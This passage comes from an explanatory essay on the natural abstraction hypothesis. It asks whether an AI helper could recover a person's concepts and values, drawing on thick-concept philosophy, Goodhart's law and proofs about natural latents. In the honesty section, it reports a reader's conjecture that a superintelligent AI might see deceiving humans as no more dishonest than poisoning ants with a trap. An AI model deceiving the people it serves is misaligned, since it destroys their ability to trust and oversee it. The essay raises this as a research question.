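Wentworth has given numerical estimates of his confidence, but the claim they apply to has changed over time. In 2020, *Alignment By Default* gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict well, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. The post argues that "human" is a natural abstraction, like "tree", and that values are a property of humans roughly as branching patterns are a property of trees. His main doubt was about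 how to treat properties of natural abstractions, as opposed to the abstractions themselves.

At the end of 2021, he explained that the 70 per cent referred to the inputs being natural abstractions, together with the hypothesis that different minds converge on such abstractions. He had by then raised it to 85 per cent or more. He was less certain about values themselves, mainly because they can differ widely between distant cultures. By late 2022, he described himself as agnostic about them and said that the 2020 post, which does read as a claim about values, had communicated the distinction poorly. These figures are one researcher's judgement, not measurements, but even the main proponent of natural latents doesn't claim that recovering them also recovers the evaluation.

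The distinction helps explain how people can disagree about values and still understand each other. In the 2021 discussion, another participant gave the example of liberty. People disagree about why liberty matters and how much of it to give up for other things, but they share the concept. This is some evidence that liberty is a natural input. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of minds, because humans have similar brains and share much of their history.

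The concepts a mind forms also depend on what it has encountered. One participant in the 2022 discussion said that most alien civilisations would have the concept of a sphere, but few would think of the shape of a human body until they met humans, after which they would need a concept for it. Human values are probably more like the human shape. That is good enough for Bob, who already lives among humans, but it would not be enough for designers who hoped that a system would develop human values on its own.

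Even if goodness is a natural abstraction, Bob might mistake another one for it. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's examples pointed out that "seems good but is actually bad" may be a natural abstraction too. Someone searching a trained model for "good" would have to tell the two apart, which the commenter expected to be much harder for human values than for something like diamond.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

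Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, is more doubtful that an AI would share people's concepts. In 2022 he wrote that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth says he thinks Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least where it matters, and that this explains most of their disagreements about AI. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10 to 20 per cent. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth says, an AI might not even be able to follow instructions faithfully, because it couldn't represent what the words mean.

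Yudkowsky's reply was more specific than the 2022 statement. He expects some overlap between human and AI concepts that serve only to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap for concepts to do with possible actions, and least for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's internals as well as the environment. His example is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a property of the environment, so an AI that has nothing like effort might not have the concept. It might instead classify problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective.

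When someone asked for examples, another participant suggested "appealing" as a reflective concept, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that aren't reflective. A third participant disputed "marriage", because after a divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say that the couple had never been married, while others would say that they had. Many things that people value for their own sake, such as being happy, being free from pain and having some control over their own future, seem to be reflective in Yudkowsky's sense.

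However, Alice's internals are part of *Bob's* environment. One participant argued that any efficient predictor of human behaviour probably has fairly explicit variables for human values, because modelling people as pursuing goals is useful. The redundancy test also supports this. If Alice finds a book easy to understand, this may show both in how quickly she reads it and in how well she can retell it. Bob could then recover "easy for Alice" from her behaviour even if nothing is ever easy or difficult for him.

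Wentworth gave a similar answer about a year and a half later, in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He thought that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that models humans, though he wasn't confident. But he expected an AI to use it very differently from how a person does. Having the concept is enough for Bob to find the variables Alice cares about, even if he uses it differently. Yudkowsky's doubt is a more serious problem for anyone who expects a machine to apply human concepts to itself, or to care about them as people do.

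Bob may also find several variables where he needs one. Another commenter in the same discussion asked what a thermostat wants. It could want the right temperature at its sensor, in the whole room or in the whole world. In an evenly heated room, the sensor and the room are always at the same temperature, which makes the room's temperature redundant. But the thermostat's ordinary behaviour then doesn't show which of the two it wants to be right. To find out, one would have to make them differ, for example by holding a match to the sensor, and even then the result might be seen as a malfunction.

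### The examples nobody has worked through

Research on natural latents could in principle settle much of this by checking things people value against the conditions one by one. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, says this has hardly happened. It criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for repeatedly discussing gases, dogs, trees, biased coins and simple models of magnets, but "very rarely" friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. Much of the debate about alignment is about such concepts.

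This is one reader's impression, not a count, and there are exceptions. One is Wentworth and Lorell's discussion of laws. They argue that many citizens, police officers and courts agree on what the laws are, so the laws are redundant across them. An alien that models these people with natural latents would therefore have to include the laws. But Wentworth and Lorell explicitly set mediation aside, and they assume that a natural latent over those people exists. Laws are also an unusually favourable case, because societies work hard to keep everyone's version the same.

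*A Test Suite for Concepts* proposes a list of examples for testing the mathematics. It includes balls in general and a particular ball called Bluey, dogs in general and a fictitious dog called Fido, oranges, and a container of gas. The particular ball and dog are useful because people often love an individual rather than a category. Monogamy and consciousness are among the more abstract examples. The post doesn't yet work through any of the examples, and it leaves verbs and adjectives for later.

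On a rough analysis, friendship meets one condition for a natural latent but not the other. Let X₁ be everything Alice and her friend Ben write to each other in spring, and X₂ everything they write in autumn. The fact that they are friends is redundant, because either set of messages shows it. It doesn't mediate between the two sets, because the same jokes and grievances turn up in both. A natural latent would have to include those too, so it would be closer to this particular friendship than to friendship in general. But redundancy is enough for recovery, so Bob can still learn that they are friends from any latent that mediates between the two sets.

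Loyalty looks less likely to be a natural latent. Ben may have only one occasion in his life when standing by Alice requires a sacrifice, and the ten pleasant years before it could look the same whether or not he would make that sacrifice. His loyalty then resembles I in the two-bit example, because it matters a great deal but only one observable shows it. How he treats other people might be a second observable, though people can be loyal to one friend and not to another.

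Wentworth suggests on AXRP that when a word doesn't correspond to a natural abstraction, people who use it will keep getting confused when they talk to each other. "Friendship" probably does quite well on this test and "consciousness" rather badly. But the test involves only human speakers, so a word could pass because humans are alike.

Readers of *A Test Suite for Concepts* suggested further examples, including honesty and "chair". The reader who proposed "chair" doubted that it is a natural abstraction. Stools, rocking chairs, office chairs and airplane seats vary a lot physically, but one person can sit on any of them. That seems to be a different kind of unity from that of dogs or an ideal gas. One can recognise a dog by its face, fur, bark or genome, but chairs have no equivalent of a genome. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a wooden chair doesn't resolve this doubt, because their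 argument explains why one chair is a single object, not why chairs form a category.

Chairs have something in common that a stranger could discover. Any large, random batch of them would give much the same estimate of how high people like to sit, because the people who use chairs have similar bodies. Some general properties of chairs are therefore redundant across batches. Another reader noted that humans tend to categorise objects by shape, whereas dogs rely more on size and texture, and wondered whether useful concepts depend on one's goals. The post's author replied that minds with different senses, experiences and goals will have different concepts, but that some concepts may be so useful that nearly every mind acquires them, and that researchers will eventually be able to test this. A helper that has seen only empty furniture might sort it by material, but watching people sit down would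 give it good reason to learn what a chair is.

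## Whether evaluation is already part of the concept

So far, Bob has had to find two separate things, Alice's latent Λ and her evaluation u. These are clearly separate for temperature but less clearly so for cruelty, because someone who calls an act cruel seems to describe and condemn it at once. If so, Bob may learn something about what Alice values just by recovering her concept of cruelty.

### Thick and thin concepts

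Philosophers call concepts like cruelty *thick*. Bernard Williams introduced the term in 1985 to contrast such concepts with *thin* ones like good, bad, right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the example of selfishness: a selfish act must involve putting oneself ahead of others, whereas almost any kind of act can be bad. *Moral Perception, Thick Concepts and Perspectivalism* (Bergqvist 2018) explains Williams's view that thick concepts are both world-guided and action-guiding. Whether an act is cruel depends on the facts, and its cruelty often gives someone a reason not to do it.

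R. M. Hare thought that such concepts could be split into a descriptive part and an evaluative part. In *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, Blomberg (2007) explains that on this kind of analysis, "This is cruel" means roughly that the act has certain purely descriptive qualities and that the speaker disapproves of it because of them. Bob has been relying on the same split, treating the descriptive qualities as Λ and the disapproval as part of u.

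In 1958 Philippa Foot argued that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, and that calling it rude condemns it. If she was right, Bob could infer an evaluation from a description without further evidence about Alice.

A common reply applies the same reasoning to lewdness, a concept that many people reject. Plenty of people recognise an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it. But if such a display is lewd by definition, and lewd things are bad in some way, then they have to condemn it. Foot could answer that they are like someone who agrees that a fruit is a dried plum but won't call it a prune. Even so, the example should make Bob cautious, because he could learn exactly which things Alice's neighbours call lewd and still not know whether she minds them.

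### McDowell's argument

John McDowell's 1981 paper *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* is the usual source of the case against splitting. Its target is *non-cognitivism*, the view that moral judgements mainly express attitudes such as approval, and not beliefs that could be true or false. Blomberg reconstructs the argument with four premises:

1. People apply some moral concepts genuinely, which means that they are classifying things and not just venting their feelings.
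2. If non-cognitivism is true, anyone who applies a concept genuinely is picking out a kind of thing that exists independently of people's values.
3. If a concept picks out such a kind, an outsider could in principle learn which things fall under it.
4. At least one of the moral concepts that people apply genuinely is one that an outsider could not learn in this way, even in principle.

Suppose the concept in the fourth premise is cruelty. Since an outsider can't learn which acts are cruel, the concept doesn't pick out an independent kind. Yet people genuinely apply it, which they couldn't do if non-cognitivism were true. So non-cognitivism is false.

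McDowell mainly needs to persuade readers of the fourth premise. He imagines an outsider who watches a close-knit community use its word for some virtue and tries to predict how its members will apply the word to new cases. McDowell doubts that the outsider can always do this without at least trying to make sense of the community's admiration for the virtue, though he doesn't have to share it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* gives Margaret Little's examples of cruelty. A person can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person or forgetting to invite someone to a party. A doctor who performs a spinal tap causes more pain than the forgetful host but isn't cruel. It is hard to say what the cruel acts have in common, and what the spinal tap lacks, without using the concept of cruelty. Philosophers call a concept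 *shapeless* if nothing non-evaluative unites the cases it applies to.

Blomberg considers the argument remarkably weak for one that philosophers invoke so often, because non-cognitivists can reject any of several premises. A. J. Ayer and Charles Stevenson reject the first, Allan Gibbard and Simon Blackburn the second, and Hare the fourth. Bob can leave the dispute over non-cognitivism to them, because he only needs to know whether an outsider can learn which acts Alice would call cruel.

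Hare thought that a hard-bitten person who didn't value kindness could still predict whom others would call kind, because he could tell whom they would esteem. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes "kind" has a separate descriptive sense, which is the point in dispute. That objection seems fair. But the hard-bitten person is a better model for Bob than McDowell's outsider is, because he relies on what other people esteem, and Bob can do the same. Bob wants to know what Alice cares about, so it would be odd for him to ignore her attitudes while learning her words.

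In 1992, Stephan Burton suggested a position between Hare's and McDowell's, on which "selfish" means something like "bad in virtue of some particular instance of putting oneself first". This analysis has descriptive and evaluative parts, as Hare wanted, but the descriptive part doesn't determine which acts are selfish. Taking a benefit for oneself may be fine when two other people could have had it, but not when seven could have. On this view, Bob could recover "putting oneself first" without error and still need to know which instances are bad.

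### What finite learners can learn

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the shapelessness claim in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin by noting that moral judgements respond strongly to descriptive information. We hear that someone broke a promise and think that he acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that he did it to save a life, then return to our first judgement when we learn that many more people died because he broke the promise.

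Their main argument, which Tsu (2012) sets out in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, is about how people learn concepts. People meet only a limited number of examples, yet they can go on to apply a concept to cases they have never seen. The best explanation is that the examples have something in common which the learner has picked up. If cruel acts had nothing in common, nobody could have learned the word "cruel".

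The feature that the examples share can be complicated. Wittgenstein argued that no single feature is common to all games, only overlapping resemblances. Chess and tennis both have a winner, while tennis and bouncing a ball against a wall both use a ball. Jackson, Pettit and Smith answer that such cases still share a *disjunctive* feature, here "has a winner or uses a ball". The disjunctive feature must be more than a list of all known games, since a list wouldn't help anyone decide whether something new is a game.

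Jay Garfield objected that creatures with limited minds could learn such a feature only if it were short and clear, and hardly anyone has produced a convincing one even for games. Tsu agrees that we may remain sceptical without an account of how people pick up a pattern they can't put into words. This objection seems weak, because people recognise faces and ungrammatical sentences without being able to state the rules they follow, and nobody concludes from this that there is nothing to recognise.

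Bob has a different reason to be careful, which is that the learners in the argument are humans with human reactions. A child learns what "cruel" means partly by imagining how she would feel if someone did the same to her. Her success shows that a learner with those reactions can find a pattern in the examples, but a learner without them might find none.

Jackson's own view allows for this. *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons* quotes him as counting a similarity as descriptive even if it is salient only through its relation to the people who use the moral terms. The paper also draws a comparison with tin openers, which are all physical objects but can't be grouped together in the terms of physics, because those terms don't include purpose. Someone who watched people open tins could easily group them. Similarly, an observer who records only movements and injuries may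 find no pattern in cruel acts, while one who also records how people feel about them may find a fairly clear one.

Even if Bob can't define "cruel" without using the word, he shouldn't conclude that evaluation is part of its meaning. Pain is plausibly a descriptive concept, yet it may be just as impossible to say what all instances of pain in all sentient creatures have in common without using that concept. In *Shapelessness in Context*, Väyrynen argues that the appearance of shapelessness has general causes that aren't specific to evaluation.

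### Learnable patterns that are not natural latents

Even if what Alice calls cruel follows a learnable pattern, the theorems about natural latents might not apply to that pattern, because mediation and redundancy are much stricter requirements than learnability.

On a crude theory, an act is cruel if it causes pain and the pain isn't for the victim's benefit. Let X₁ be whether the act causes pain and X₂ whether it lacks a benefit for the victim, with the two independent and each true half the time. Four examples are enough to teach this rule. But a person who knows only that an act causes pain has one full bit of uncertainty about whether it is cruel, since it could be a spinal tap that benefits the patient. If she knows that it causes no pain, she is certain it isn't cruel. Knowing only X₁ therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, and so does knowing only X₂. This means cruelty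 is far from redundant over these observables.

The verdict doesn't mediate between X₁ and X₂ either. They start out independent, but once she knows that an act wasn't cruel, learning that it was painful tells her that it must have benefited the victim. Given the verdict, each observable provides an average of about 0.19 bits of information about the other. So a concept that takes four examples to learn can fail both conditions.

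As with the keepsake and the missing uncle, choosing different observables may help. Let X₁ be Alice's reaction to an act and X₂ her friend Ben's. If the two nearly always agree about what is cruel, either reaction alone is enough to infer how people like them would classify the act. That classification is then nearly redundant, so Bob can recover it even if it doesn't mediate between the two reactions, just as he could recover the fact that Alice and Ben are friends.

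Wentworth and Lorell argue in this way that an alien could discover a society's laws, but the method works better for some words than for others. If Ben agrees with only nine in ten of Alice's verdicts, both when she applies the word and when she doesn't, her verdict leaves as much doubt about his as a face left about a friend's happiness. The doubt would be greater for words like "lewd" and "rude", whose use varies a good deal between generations and cultures. Where people do agree, Bob recovers the concept they share, but he misses any usage peculiar to Alice because it doesn't show up in Ben's reactions.

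### Ant traps and white flags

In the comments on *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a reader suggested adding honesty, a thick concept, to the list of examples. This was partly because much alignment work aims to make AI systems honest, and partly because it wasn't clear to them that honesty makes sense from the point of view of a goal-directed agent.

The reader gave the example of an ant trap, which works because ants carry poison home as if it were food. Whoever sets the trap deceives the ants, yet we would hardly call that person dishonest. The reader's explanation was that honesty concerns communication between agents, and we don't think of ourselves as communicating with ants. The reader then asked why a superintelligent AI would see humans any differently. If honesty applies only among agents on a similar level who trade with each other, a system could have the human concept exactly right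 and still not think it applied to its dealings with us.

Other cases in the discussion involve war. One participant hesitated to class an ambush with ordinary dishonesty, even though it deceives the enemy. But waving a white flag and then attacking whoever comes to accept the surrender is dishonest, and worse than feeding false information to a spy, because both sides want to keep surrender available as a way of communicating.

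These verdicts suggest a description of dishonesty with no obvious evaluation in it. Perhaps an act is dishonest if it creates a false belief through a channel of communication that both parties rely on. False surrender fits this description, but ambushes and ant traps don't. Bob could look for such channels without a view on whether deceiving people through them is bad.

Another participant proposed instead that honesty belongs with concepts such as "pest", "roadblock" and "contamination", in which a judgement of whether the thing is good or bad is "effectively wrapped up into the definition." On this view, because laying an ambush is sometimes good, it could be at most an edge case of dishonesty, even if it matched dishonesty in every other respect. The participant added that people tend to describe their own deceptions as strategic and other people's as dishonest.

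The war cases can't decide between these explanations, because the deception that uses a shared channel is also the one that people condemn. We need cases with only one of these features. Suppose a neighbour kills a dog by leaving out a poisoned sausage. He has deceived the dog and done something terrible, but "dishonest" is the wrong word for it, so being bad isn't enough to make a deception dishonest. Suppose instead that a woman tells a soldier that nobody is hiding in her attic, when a family is. She has used ordinary speech to create a false belief, and she was right to do it. Most people would agree that she lied, but many would be reluctant to call her dishonest.

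If that is how people use the word, honesty fits Burton's analysis quite well. The descriptive part excludes the sausage, and the evaluative part makes us hesitate about the woman. Bob's plan is then circular, because he wanted to recover Alice's concept before finding her evaluation, but he needs some of it to recover the concept.

Bob can avoid this problem by estimating both together. If he already knows that two acts involve the same sort of deception, and Alice calls one dishonest and the other shrewd, her choice of words is evidence about which one she approves of. Many other pairs of words work the same way, such as "thrifty" and "stingy" or "curious" and "nosy". Bob still has to make assumptions about how her attitudes lead to her words, as he does with any statement. If she is being sarcastic, he will mistake her approval for disapproval, or the reverse.

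### Whether different aims produce different abstractions

Thick concepts are one way for values to get into a world model, but values may affect *all* of an agent's concepts, because people who want different things may divide up the world differently. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis say that two people who both use the words "good food" have different abstractions if one thinks of pizza and the other thinks of fish. Defenders answer that both people share the concept of food and want to eat something tasty, and differ only in what they find tasty.

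Suppose dinner could be pizza, pasta or fish, or could fail to happen in any of three ways. Alice values the three meals at 10, 9 and 8, Ben values them at 8, 9 and 10, and both value no dinner at 0. If Bob has only the latent "dinner or no dinner", he can see that both want dinner. Even if he picks a meal at random, each gets at least 8 out of 10.

But this works only because the meals differ so little. If Ben is allergic to fish and values it at −100, Bob can no longer use the shared latent to choose safely and has to go back to the individual meals. So people with different tastes can share an abstraction, as the friends who disagreed about blue cheese did, but it may leave out what each of them most needs a helper to know.

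Martín Soto and Wentworth have published a conversation on whether natural abstractions depend on the observer. The theorems settle part of this question, since two agents' exact natural latents over the same observables match even if the agents want different things. But they don't determine which observables an agent will attend to or how finely it will measure them.

Physics offers examples for both sides. A long list of particle positions may turn out to describe two bodies orbiting each other. The positions and velocities of the two bodies are then enough to predict roughly what happens next, and this fact about the system would hold for any observer. But deriving the laws of heat from molecules requires deciding which differences between molecular states to ignore, and sceptics about natural abstractions argue that different observers could reasonably make different choices.

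Alice's values can influence her latents before the theorems apply, by directing her attention. If she watches for humiliation and Bob records only injuries, they don't have the same observables, and he has no guarantee of finding what she means by cruelty. Her attention is also weak evidence about her values, because a detailed set of concepts suggests that something matters to her but doesn't show whether she wants more or less of it. A parent who can distinguish five kinds of crying presumably cares about the baby, but a cancer specialist can distinguish many more kinds of tumour and wants to eliminate them.

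Current AI systems have learned largely from human text and photographs, which reflect human choices about what is worth recording. Their grasp of human concepts is therefore weaker evidence that any mind would converge on those concepts. But the same training should help them understand thick concepts. A system that has read many accusations of cruelty, along with the excuses people offered, is very unlike McDowell's outsider. A mind that learned about the world only through physical instruments would be closer to him.

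### What a value-laden latent would reveal

If Hare was right, Bob can recover the descriptive part of Alice's concepts without understanding her attitudes, and he learns nothing about her attitudes by doing so. If McDowell was right, some of her concepts are harder to recover, because Bob has to understand what she and her community care about in order to apply them. But once he has recovered them, he knows some of what she values.

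McDowell's view is also a problem for the earlier argument about Alice's twin, who has the same world model but the opposite evaluation. If condemning cruelty is part of having the concept of cruelty, someone who loves what Alice hates can't have exactly her world model, and Bob could in principle tell the twins apart by their latents.

Sadists make it hard to believe that understanding a concept like cruelty requires sharing the attitude that goes with it. A skilled tormentor often knows better than a kind person which remark will be cruel, and chooses it for that reason. He understands why other people condemn cruelty but doesn't share their attitude. McDowell allows for such people when he says that an outsider need not share a community's admiration. So even if Bob must understand the point of a concept to recover it, he learns only the attitude that usually goes with it. Alice probably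 shares that attitude, since sadists are rare, but to conclude this Bob has to rely on that fact about people as well as on her latents.

Suppose she does share it, and calls an act cruel exactly when it causes pain and she thinks it bad. If half of all acts cause pain, and she thinks half of those acts and half of the rest are bad, she will call a quarter of all acts cruel. Bob then knows that she thinks those acts bad, but there is still a one in three chance that she thinks any other act bad. On average, knowing whether she would call an act cruel gives him about 0.31 of the one bit he needs to know whether she thinks it bad. He can learn more about which acts she thinks bad by recovering more of her thick concepts, such as unfairness, disloyalty and dishonesty, but he won't learn from them how she weighs one against another.

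## How small errors in a recovered latent affect value

In practice, Bob will recover Alice's latents only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems allow for this, but they measure the error in bits, and Alice needs to know how much harm it could do. Suppose Bob's version Λ′ leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about her latent Λ, so that H(Λ | Λ′) ≤ ε. If ε is small, one can guess Λ correctly from Λ′ with high probability, which a footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open. A short derivation shows how high that probability is.

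### From bits to worth

Take one state of Λ′, and let e be the chance that Bob's best guess about Λ is wrong when he sees it. If e is at most ½, merge all the wrong answers into one. Merging can only reduce the uncertainty, and what remains is the entropy of a coin that lands one way with probability e. That entropy is 0 when e is 0 and 1 bit when e is ½. In between, it lies above the straight line joining those two points, so it is at least 2e. If e is more than ½, no state of Λ has a probability above 1 − e. The uncertainty is then at least −log₂(1 − e), which is also at least 2e. Averaging over the states of Λ′ gives

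P(Bob's best guess is wrong) ≤ ε / 2

With ε = 0.01, Bob misreads the state with probability at most 0.005. If Alice loses at most 1,000,000 units when he misreads it, her expected loss is at most 5,000 units.

The loss can be that large. Suppose Alice cares whether her brother is ill, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Bob's latent gives the right answer in 99 cases out of 100 and reads "unclear" in the other, which leaves a full bit of doubt in that case and an average of 0.01 bits overall. Bob guesses wrong in half of the unclear cases, or 0.5 per cent of all cases. If the same 0.01 bits were spread evenly over all cases, he would be wrong only about 0.09 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of about 860. But doubt confined to a few cases is easier to deal with, because Bob knows which cases are unclear and can ask Alice about them. If the doubt is spread evenly, he never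 knows when to ask.

Bob can also guess cautiously. If overlooking an illness loses Alice a million units of value and an unnecessary visit to the doctor loses her 10, he should treat every unclear case as an illness, which cuts the expected loss to 0.05. He needs to know Alice's evaluation to do this, because conditional entropy doesn't distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones. Conditional entropy can also be high when the error is harmless. If a thermometer shows the bath's temperature to a hundredth of a degree, not knowing the last digit leaves about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, but Alice wouldn't notice the difference.

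The theorems don't bound the loss from misreading a state. To keep the expected loss in the first example below 1 unit, Bob would need an ε of 0.000002 bits. Errors also add up across latents. If Alice cares about 20 latents and Bob recovers each to within 0.01 bits, the chance that he misreads at least one can be as high as 10 per cent.

### Goodhart's law

The bound holds only for the probability distribution used to measure ε, which describes the worlds Alice and Bob expect when nobody interferes. But Bob intends to choose between actions, and his choices may lead to the states he misreads.

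Suppose each option open to Bob has a 0.5 per cent chance of being harmful to Alice but looking better to him than any option he reads correctly. If he takes the first option that comes up, he has a 0.5 per cent chance of choosing one of these misread options. If he compares 1,000 independent options and takes the one that looks best, he will choose a misread option if there is at least one among them, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. If such a choice means a loss of 1,000,000 for Alice, her expected loss rises from 5,000 to about 993,000.

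More generally, picking the best-looking of n options makes any kind of outcome at most n times as likely as it would be with a single option. The chance of an error is therefore at most nε/2. With ε = 0.01, this limit reaches 1 at 200 options, so it is uninformative if Bob compares 200 or more.

This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For instance, a blood test for a disease that Alice's brother has might be right for 199 out of 200 untreated people. If Bob searches for a drug that makes the brother's test come out normal, he may find one that changes the blood but leaves the disease alone. The test was accurate in untreated people because little except the disease affected the result, but the drug affects it too.

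A more careful Bob would calculate each option's expected worth, allowing for the chance that he is misreading it. He would then avoid options that may look good only because he has misread them. This works if his probabilities are right for the options he is comparing, but a wide search tends to turn up unusual options, about which he has the least evidence.

### Two models that almost agree

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob give the observables exactly the same probabilities. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that the match can fail badly when those probabilities differ.

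Let X₁ be a million random bits sent down a line, and X₂ the million bits that come out. If the line works, X₂ equals X₁, and the message is an exact natural latent. If the line is broken, X₂ is unrelated noise, so the natural latent is *empty*, meaning that it has only one value. Alice gives a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the line being broken, and Bob gives the same probability to its working.

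The message meets the natural latent conditions for Alice to within about a billionth of a bit, and the empty latent meets them equally well for Bob. But her latent contains a million bits and his contains none, so he can't learn anything from his latent about what the message said, even if that is what she cares about.

The usual measure of the distance between two distributions is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average amount of evidence, in bits, that data from one distribution provides for that distribution over the other. Alice's and Bob's distributions are about 50 bits apart in either direction, which is as much evidence as fifty heads in a row provide that a coin has two heads rather than being fair. With a longer message of 2⁵⁰ bits and a smaller chance of error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the distributions are only about 100 bits apart, but the latents differ by about a quadrillion bits and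 are even more accurate than before.

Alice's and Bob's distributions are close as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but one could argue that the two don't almost agree at all, since each is practically certain of what the other thinks practically impossible. The post accepts that the distributions are intuitively very different and that a different measure of distance might solve the problem. But the Kullback–Leibler divergence has convenient mathematical properties, and one aim of the research programme is to connect its results to similar mathematics in thermodynamics.

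The example also applies to one person at two times, since 50 bits of evidence would turn Bob's view into Alice's. A commenter doubted that this was a defect. Researchers could have two competing theories of how to predict brain activity, and may rightly change their whole picture of the brain after reading only the abstract of a short paper whose experiment decides between them. The commenter suggested calling two models close if they lead to similar policies, which would require considering the effects of interventions. That would suit Bob better than a measure in bits, because he affects Alice through his decisions. Another participant worried that the result undermines the hope of translating between people and AI systems. The reply was that a person's experience and a language model's training data probably don't differ in the way these two distributions do.

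### Resampling and separate hypotheses

One possible repair is *resampling*, which *Calculating natural latents via resampling* presents as a way to find a natural latent without knowing in advance what it is. One draws a new value for every observable, conditional on the old values of the others. With two observables, one draws a new X₁ given the old X₂ and a new X₂ given the old X₁. The new values together serve as the latent, with errors comparable to those of the best latent available.

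The new values are almost always two copies of the message in Alice's model and noise in Bob's, so the two latents still differ by roughly a million bits. But Alice and Bob now agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent would imply about the observables. If Bob found that both new values were the same million-bit string, he too would conclude that the line had worked and that the string was the message.

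This gives Bob a way to interpret Alice's latent, although two people whose probabilities differ by 100 bits can still disagree about what almost certainly happened. In an addition to the 2024 post, its authors proved that resampling gives some bound for any pair of distributions. They called the bound mediocre because it worsens in proportion to the number of observables. Using only a few observables at a time avoids most of that problem, and they expected a better proof to improve the bound.

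A commenter questioned whether realistic agents would get into this position. When people have two incompatible hypotheses about a system, they usually keep a separate set of concepts for each and try to find out which hypothesis is true, rather than forming one blended set.

This objection seems right, at least for the broken line. Suppose the latent records whether the line works and, if it does, what the message was. This latent mediates exactly for both Alice and Bob. Observing either end of the line leaves less than a ten-trillionth of a bit of doubt about it, all of it about whether the line works. The latent is therefore natural in both models, with smaller errors than the latents in the counterexample. If both agents use it, they share a variable and disagree only about whether the line works, which they can settle by testing it. But the natural latent conditions don't require anyone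 to choose this latent over the others.

A follow-up post, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024), gives a condition under which a latent that is approximately natural over a weighted average of several distributions is also approximately natural over each one separately. The condition is that the latent's errors stay the same under small changes in the weights. A reader illustrated this with a trading firm that averages several models of the stock market. If one of the models just produces random prices, no latent that explains how real prices move together will meet this condition.

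Even then, a tiny average error guarantees almost nothing about a case that both agents consider very unlikely, however much that case matters to Alice. The redundancy error under one distribution can be as large as the error under the average, divided by that distribution's weight. Alice gives the broken line a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, so with an average error of a billionth of a bit, her error could be about a million bits if the line is broken.

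### Stochastic and deterministic natural latents

Most of the natural latents so far have been *deterministic*, meaning that each observable alone nearly determines them. A *stochastic* natural latent satisfies a weaker redundancy condition, in which the latent can remain uncertain once you know either observable, but the other observable provides almost no further information about it. In symbols, the stochastic condition requires I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) to be small, and the deterministic condition requires H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) to be small.

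A reader of one of the posts gave the example of a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples when it is cold enough. Someone who has seen the mirror learns little more about the temperature by looking at the skin, but still doesn't know the exact temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent. Whether it is cold enough for fog and goose pimples is a deterministic natural latent, provided, as another reader noted, that both start at about the same temperature.

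Stochastic natural latents are much less useful to Bob. Two of them over the same observables need not be isomorphic, because a latent that combines the temperature with an unrelated die roll still satisfies the conditions. The ε/2 rule doesn't help either, because a foggy mirror may leave several bits of uncertainty about the temperature.

It would therefore help to know that wherever there is a stochastic natural latent, there is also a deterministic one. This is easy to show in the exact case. For the approximate case, Wentworth and Lorell published an attempted proof in August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They claimed that the deterministic latent's errors would be at most about nine times as large as the stochastic latent's. One step was invalid and they couldn't repair it, so they added a note to the announcement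 of their September paper saying the problem was still open.

On 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a new proof, which he had produced with the help of language models and checked with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. It shows that, for any two observables with finitely many values, the total error of the best deterministic latent is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Contributors have since reduced this factor to 698 and then to 96, while other work suggests that it can't be lower than about 1.95. A language model may prove a slightly different statement from the one intended, but the new proof also establishes a formal version of the conjecture that another researcher had written independently before the announcement.

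With a factor of 96, the total error of the stochastic latent must be at most about 0.0001 bits to guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits. The theorem also doesn't show that the deterministic latent is the one Alice cares about. In the example of the mirror and the skin, the deterministic latent gives only whether the room is cold, and she may care about the temperature itself.

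### How accurate a natural latent can be

*Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a post from July 2026, examines how small the errors can be. In its example, two cameras film the same room from opposite corners, and the latent is the concept they share, "what's in the room." The *remainder* is what someone who had watched the first camera's footage could still learn about the latent from the second's. This is the redundancy error of a stochastic natural latent.

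The post gives exact answers for two jointly Gaussian observables, which follow a two-dimensional bell curve. If their correlation ρ is below 1, any latent with no remainder on either side carries no information about them. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, an earlier post in the series, most other pairs of variables have no exact natural latent either.

For any distribution, the two remainders add up to

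I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

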